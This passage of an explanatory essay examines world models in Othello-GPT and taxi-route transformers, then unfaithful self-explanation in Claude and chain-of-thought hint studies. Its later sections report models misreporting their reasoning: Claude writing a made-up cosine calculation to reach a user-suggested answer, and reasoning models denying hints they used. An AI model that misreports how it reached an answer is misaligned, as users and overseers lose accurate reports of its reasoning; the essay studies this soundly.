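| Taxi, random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The fall from 99% to 69% understates the problem because, apparently, a single forced detour was usually enough to make the model fail. Judging from the training data, the shortest routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour ($0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$), which is close to the 69% the model completed.

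The first column is less reliable evidence. A model failed on a pair of routes if any turn in 30 sampled continuations was acceptable after one route but not the other. If each continuation had 50 turns, a model inconsistent about one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. This could explain the random-wanderings model's 0.50, since that model did well on everything else in the table. It can't explain why the shortest-routes model failed to tell positions apart or cope with detours.

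Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program added a false street only when it could not fit a route to the real streets. The map from the model trained on random wanderings still had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. But this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they changed only one turn in each faulty route, while a model that has gone wrong may make several wrong turns in a row.

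In both settings, the model trained on random data coped with detours, unlike the model trained on purposeful data. This is probably because shortest routes and expert games show very few of the possible steps, so a model can predict them without learning where the other steps lead. The probe scores fit this pattern. The probe's 91% accuracy on the championship version of Othello-GPT means about six wrong squares on each board, compared with about one for the version trained on random games.

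The shortest-routes model may have represented its location roughly correctly but been unable to use that information after a detour, since none of its training routes contained a wrong turn. Editing the location represented inside the model and checking which turn it takes next would help distinguish a poor map from a good map that the model doesn't use, but nobody in this study did this with any of the taxi models.

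Larger language models showed a similar gap in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases.

### What the models carry over to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

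$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair because the orbit model may have lacked information that the comparison model had. The formula for the force requires the planet's mass, but when a star is far heavier than its planet, the orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. This wouldn't explain why the orbit model ignored distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

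The 2025 study also gave every Othello board a random label, trained models further on a few labelled games, and tested whether they gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a *transformer*, the design behind Othello-GPT and most language models, scored 0.703. A copy with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708, so learning to predict moves had not helped. The researchers also trained models of another design to write out the whole board. These models often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models carry over which moves are legal rather than the board itself.

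This doesn't necessarily contradict the editing experiments, because further training changes a model's weights and so, like a retraining test, doesn't show what the original model used.

Researchers also disagree about how Othello-GPT works out the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which found that such a model uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. Each rule might cover only a few squares and a few kinds of move. This is compatible with the editing results, because hundreds of local rules could together fill in a board that the model then uses.

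Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on how the term is defined. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has settled on a weak definition: an internal representation from which the hidden state, here the board, can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT meets that definition even if it computes the board by rules of thumb. *MetaOthello* also sets a harder task, with several versions of the rules under which the same moves lead to different boards.

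### Grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding and say what researchers would have to find inside a model to credit it with each.

A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature responds to a thing in its many different forms. Researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and amplifying it enough made the model output claims to be the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding requires the model to connect features into facts and, in its more advanced form, to update those facts as the world changes. A model has *principled*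 understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that covers them all.

Beckmann and Queloz credit Othello-GPT with the second grade of understanding, in its more advanced form. They consider a sceptic who compares it to a climate model. An expert could find jet streams in the climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple linear form, that its representations of the squares are arranged somewhat like the board, and that editing these representations changes its moves.

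The third reply is by far the strongest. A climate model might also store something in a simple form by accident, and Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the board's layout even when they probed an untrained model. Beckmann and Queloz admit that nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the layout. But even the third reply may not satisfy the sceptic, because changing the winds inside a climate model would change its forecast too. Causal influence alone therefore doesn't distinguish Othello-GPT from a climate model. The sceptic could be wrong about the climate model, or understanding could require more than a state that the system uses.

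By the same standard, the case for the taxi model trained on shortest routes is weaker. A probe can read the current location from the model, but no editing experiment has shown that the model uses it, and the model treats the same intersection differently depending on the route taken to reach it. The case for the model trained on random wanderings is stronger, but its map contains streets that don't exist, and Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding depends on connections that exist in the real world. The orbit model clearly lacks the third grade, since it applied a different law to each sample. Othello-GPT probably lacks it too if it relies on hundreds of local rules, because a compact procedure would apply a single rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board.

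### Whether the board is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the argument that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things as a result.

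They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief. It should be accurate and coherent, it should work uniformly across different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Othello-GPT's board representation does well on accuracy and, based on the edits, on use. The same kind of probe works on every square, though less accurately towards the end of the game. The taxi model trained on shortest routes does fairly well on accuracy and badly on coherence, and there is no result for use. So far, these results agree with Beckmann and Queloz.

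However, Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something more specific, an internal mark that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, with a direction for "this square is mine", but it has no general mark for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the Othello probes as a success in areas "other than belief". Othello-GPT could therefore have Beckmann and Queloz's second grade of understanding without having beliefs in this sense. It would be even further from meeting Brandom's condition that a believer can use what it believes as a reason.

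### Whether the models know that a move is legal

*Defining Knowledge* (2024), by Constanza Fierro and colleagues, applies definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models. The choice of definition matters here because it changes how the models rank.

Suppose that a prediction counts as a belief that the next step is possible. If knowledge is just true belief, both taxi models and both versions of Othello-GPT almost always know that the next step is possible. A reliabilist would say nearly the same, as long as the reference class contains only ordinary routes and games. By that standard, the shortest-routes model knows its next turn about as well as Othello-GPT knows its next move, although the taxi model's map is poor and Othello-GPT's board is accurate. Beckmann and Queloz would disagree, because they consider how a model gets its answers as well as how often it is right.

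If the reference class includes detours, the shortest-routes model is no longer reliable, but the random-games version of Othello-GPT still is. Safety gives a similar result, since the same belief about the same turn could be safe on a day with no road closures and unsafe on a day with many.

An internalist who requires reasons would say that none of the models knows, since none can cite its board or its map to support a move. A driver who follows the taxi model's directions could cite its record, as the pathologist could cite the pigeons', but she could not learn from a record of ordinary days that one closed road is usually enough to make the directions fail. She would need to have seen the detour tests to know when to stop following the directions.

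## A language model that adds correctly and misdescribes how

Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so nobody can ask it how it chose one. A chatbot will answer such a question, but its explanation can be wrong even when its result is right. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Many people learn this method at school, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one.

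### Two paths to 95

The model uses two paths at once to reach the answer. One path estimates the size of the sum. An internal feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activates another for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5, much as people remember that 6 and 9 make 15.

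Neither path gives the answer by itself, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away. The estimate can therefore be quite rough, because combining it with the last digit gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

The model's explanation correctly included the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the two paths corresponds to carrying a 1 or adding the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversational version of the question and found the same features as for the bare sum, so the wording hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

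The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, many of which presumably mention carrying. It learned to add because training favoured whatever weights produced the right digits. Nothing in this process required the model's explanations to match how it adds.

The last-digit feature is also active when nobody has asked for a sum. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year. When the model predicted the year in a citation of that volume, the feature for 6 and 9 was active. The researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

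### How the researchers traced the paths

Most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name, and only a few are active at a time. They ran a prompt through this substitute and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then dropped the minor contributions, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the result as a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

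A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed or swapped features in the original and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Others had used similar interventions to test Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as an error term that they can't interpret. They also copy the original's *attention*, the part that moves information between words, without explaining why it moves what it does. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even those explanations cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A carrying step could be hidden in the part they couldn't interpret, so we can be more confident that the model uses the two paths than that it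 uses nothing else.

### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give confident and false accounts of their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop, who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, said which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

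The interviewer then asked them why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson write that many gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying to test whether smell influenced people's choices, and they weren't sure why position mattered. They suggest that shoppers like to look at everything before choosing, and so favour what they see last.

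Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. The best evidence for this is another of their experiments, in which 152 students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. The students who had not read it predicted almost the same thing about themselves. If people who never had an experience describe its influence the same way as people who did, the description probably doesn't come from observing the influence. The explanation of Claude's mistake is similar, except that Claude relied on its training text and the students relied on common beliefs about what moves readers.

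Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, which makes the claim hard to test. They also said that a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. They argued that psychologists should ask when people have this access, not whether they have it.

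Nisbett and Wilson had admitted some weaknesses themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other experiments, people may have been right that something else influenced them more than the factor the researchers had changed. But the shoppers can't all have been right about the stockings, because there was no difference in quality to notice.

### Hints that models do not mention

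Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that this *chain of thought*, which users may take as a record of how the model reached its answer, can leave out an important influence on that answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the basic finding that text suggesting a particular answer can shift a model's answers considerably without being mentioned in the written reasoning.

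*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of the test. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option. They count how often the model's reasoning mentions this hint in the cases where it switches to the professor's answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran tests with hints on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* itself reports 74.8% for the same model. The gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as the model's general honesty rate, since the result could depend on the questions, the hints and what the researchers count as an acknowledgement.

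Even a completely candid model might not score 100%. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions, but would have switched on 8 of them anyway because its output varies between attempts. It should then mention the hint as an influence on only 32 of the 40, or 80%. Nisbett and Wilson had a similar problem when they asked people whether some words they had memorised had affected their answers in a later task. For one answer, the number of people who reported an influence was 244% of the estimated number influenced. A model could also mention a hint that made no difference.

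*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if the text is an incomplete summary, because leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites worse cases, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and still used them.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which the written reasoning was misleading throughout. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't easily calculate that cosine. It wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning consistently led to those instead. On an easier problem that required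 the square root of 64, it always calculated 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever they suggested.

In another example from the same study, Claude gave its real reason for an answer. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, its most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a different diagnosis.

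A chain of thought can also be part of the basis for an answer, because the model reads what it has already written as it continues. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer.

### Evidence of some self-access

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it when asked. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, stated that its code was insecure.

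If this is knowledge, it is knowledge of a tendency, and it may not extend to the basis of any one decision. A gambler can know that he takes risks without knowing why he backed a particular horse. The training might also have strengthened a general association with recklessness that affected the model's choices and its self-descriptions separately.

*Looking Inward* (2024) compared models trained to predict their own behaviour with other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did, and it adjusted its predictions when the researchers changed how it behaved. It must therefore have used something besides the data. But a model might do this by working through the imagined situation and reporting the result, as a person can predict her answer to a sum by doing it.

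Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for more direct evidence by injecting a concept into a model's activations. To get the pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded the model's activations on a question about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before using the word and then named the right concept.

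Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time. That figure slightly overstates its performance because it comes from the best layer and strength he tried. None of the standard models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though some versions with less training to refuse requests often did. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable.

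There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, which would make Zalabardo's ratio for a positive report about 7 or more. A denial is much weaker evidence. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study that uses this method, the prompt says that half of the trials will contain an injection. If Lindsey's rates held there and every failure to detect an injection were a denial, only about 56% of the model's denials would be correct.

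In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it made no sense, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had intended the word. The model said the word was an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as an introspective answer should. Its claim to have intended the word was still false, because Lindsey had inserted it.

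### Which internal states a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal states it can report. They measured how a small change in the activations at one point affects the words the model may output later, averaged over a thousand varied texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

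Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its last-layer activations at the same or a later position. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives a direction in the activations for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers call states that combine a few of these directions the *J-space*.

They then split the model's representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap its choice for another. Swapping only the inside part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

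The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so its effect on reports is unsurprising. They also found that the model reasons with it. Sonnet 4.5 correctly completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in its J-space although the prompt didn't contain the word. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the model had explained that it was thinking of a spider, it would have been right about the basis of its answer.

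Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65, but the same kind of change didn't affect where the model broke lines. So the model didn't use the number it reported to decide where to break a line.

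Something similar may explain the mistake about carrying. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its J-space in that order. These are the results of the steps and don't show how the model calculated them. (Nisbett and Wilson quote a psychologist who said in 1962 that people are conscious of the results of thinking but not the process.) No single word means "a sum near 92", so the model may have no easy way to report a feature for it. This is a guess, because nobody has looked for Haiku's two paths in its J-space, and the method mostly finds concepts that a single word can express.

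### Having a reason and using it

Suppose Claude believes that 36 and 59 make 95. The carrying explanation is an excellent reason to believe this, and Claude can give it when asked, whereas real chick sexers often can't give a reason when a bird is hard to sex. An internalist might therefore say that Claude's belief is justified.

But philosophers distinguish between having a good justification for a belief, which they call *propositional* justification, and holding the belief *because of* that justification, which they call *doxastic* justification. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence but convicts because he dislikes the defendant's face has only propositional justification. Most philosophers think knowledge requires doxastic justification. Claude's explanation gives it a justification for believing the sum is 95, but it didn't reach that belief by carrying.

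Keith Lehrer, who invented Mr Truetemp, rejected this requirement. In 1971 he described a lawyer whose trust in tarot cards convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. Because of the cards, he looks at the evidence again and finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He understands the argument, but strong emotions would stop him accepting its conclusion if he didn't trust the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Someone who agrees could also say that Claude knows the sum, even though it didn't use the reasons it gives. Many philosophers disagree about the lawyer, since he would have believed the cards whatever the evidence was.

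Claude is in a better position than the lawyer because its real method is also a good one. If a sum is within five of 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95. Looser internalism requires only suitable inner states, so the two paths might justify the belief even though Claude can't describe them. An internalist who requires reasons that the believer can find by reflection would be less satisfied, since Claude found the wrong ones.

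The cosine case is worse on every version. The written calculation isn't a justification, because the model chose the number 0.8 to fit the answer. The real basis for the answer was someone else's claim to have worked it out. That could be a good reason, as testimony often is, but the model instead presented a calculation it hadn't done.

A reason that comes too late to produce a belief could still help sustain it. A mathematician may guess a theorem, prove it later, and from then on believe it because of the proof. To test whether Claude's explanation works like this, a researcher could change the written explanation so that it arrives at 85, then ask for the sum again. If Claude corrected the explanation and kept its answer, the two paths would probably still be the basis for its answer. If it changed its answer to 85, it would be relying on the explanation, in this case mistakenly.

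For a reliabilist, none of this affects whether Claude knows the sum, provided it adds reliably. But "the sum is 95" and "I carried the 1" are separate claims, and each needs its own track record. Someone who only wants the sum can check it by following the carrying explanation line by line, whether or not Claude used that method. To predict Claude's mistakes, though, she needs to know about the two paths. If she relied on the carrying explanation, she might expect mistakes mainly in sums that involve carrying, but a bad estimate could put the answer off by ten in any sum.

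A model's wrong account of how it reached an answer matters even more when the hidden influence is the user. Suppose a doctor mentions the diagnosis she suspects and asks a model for its opinion. It agrees and gives a page of sound medical reasons that don't mention her suggestion. She might take this as independent support, but if her suggestion decided the answer, she has only got her own opinion back, as von Osten did from his horse.
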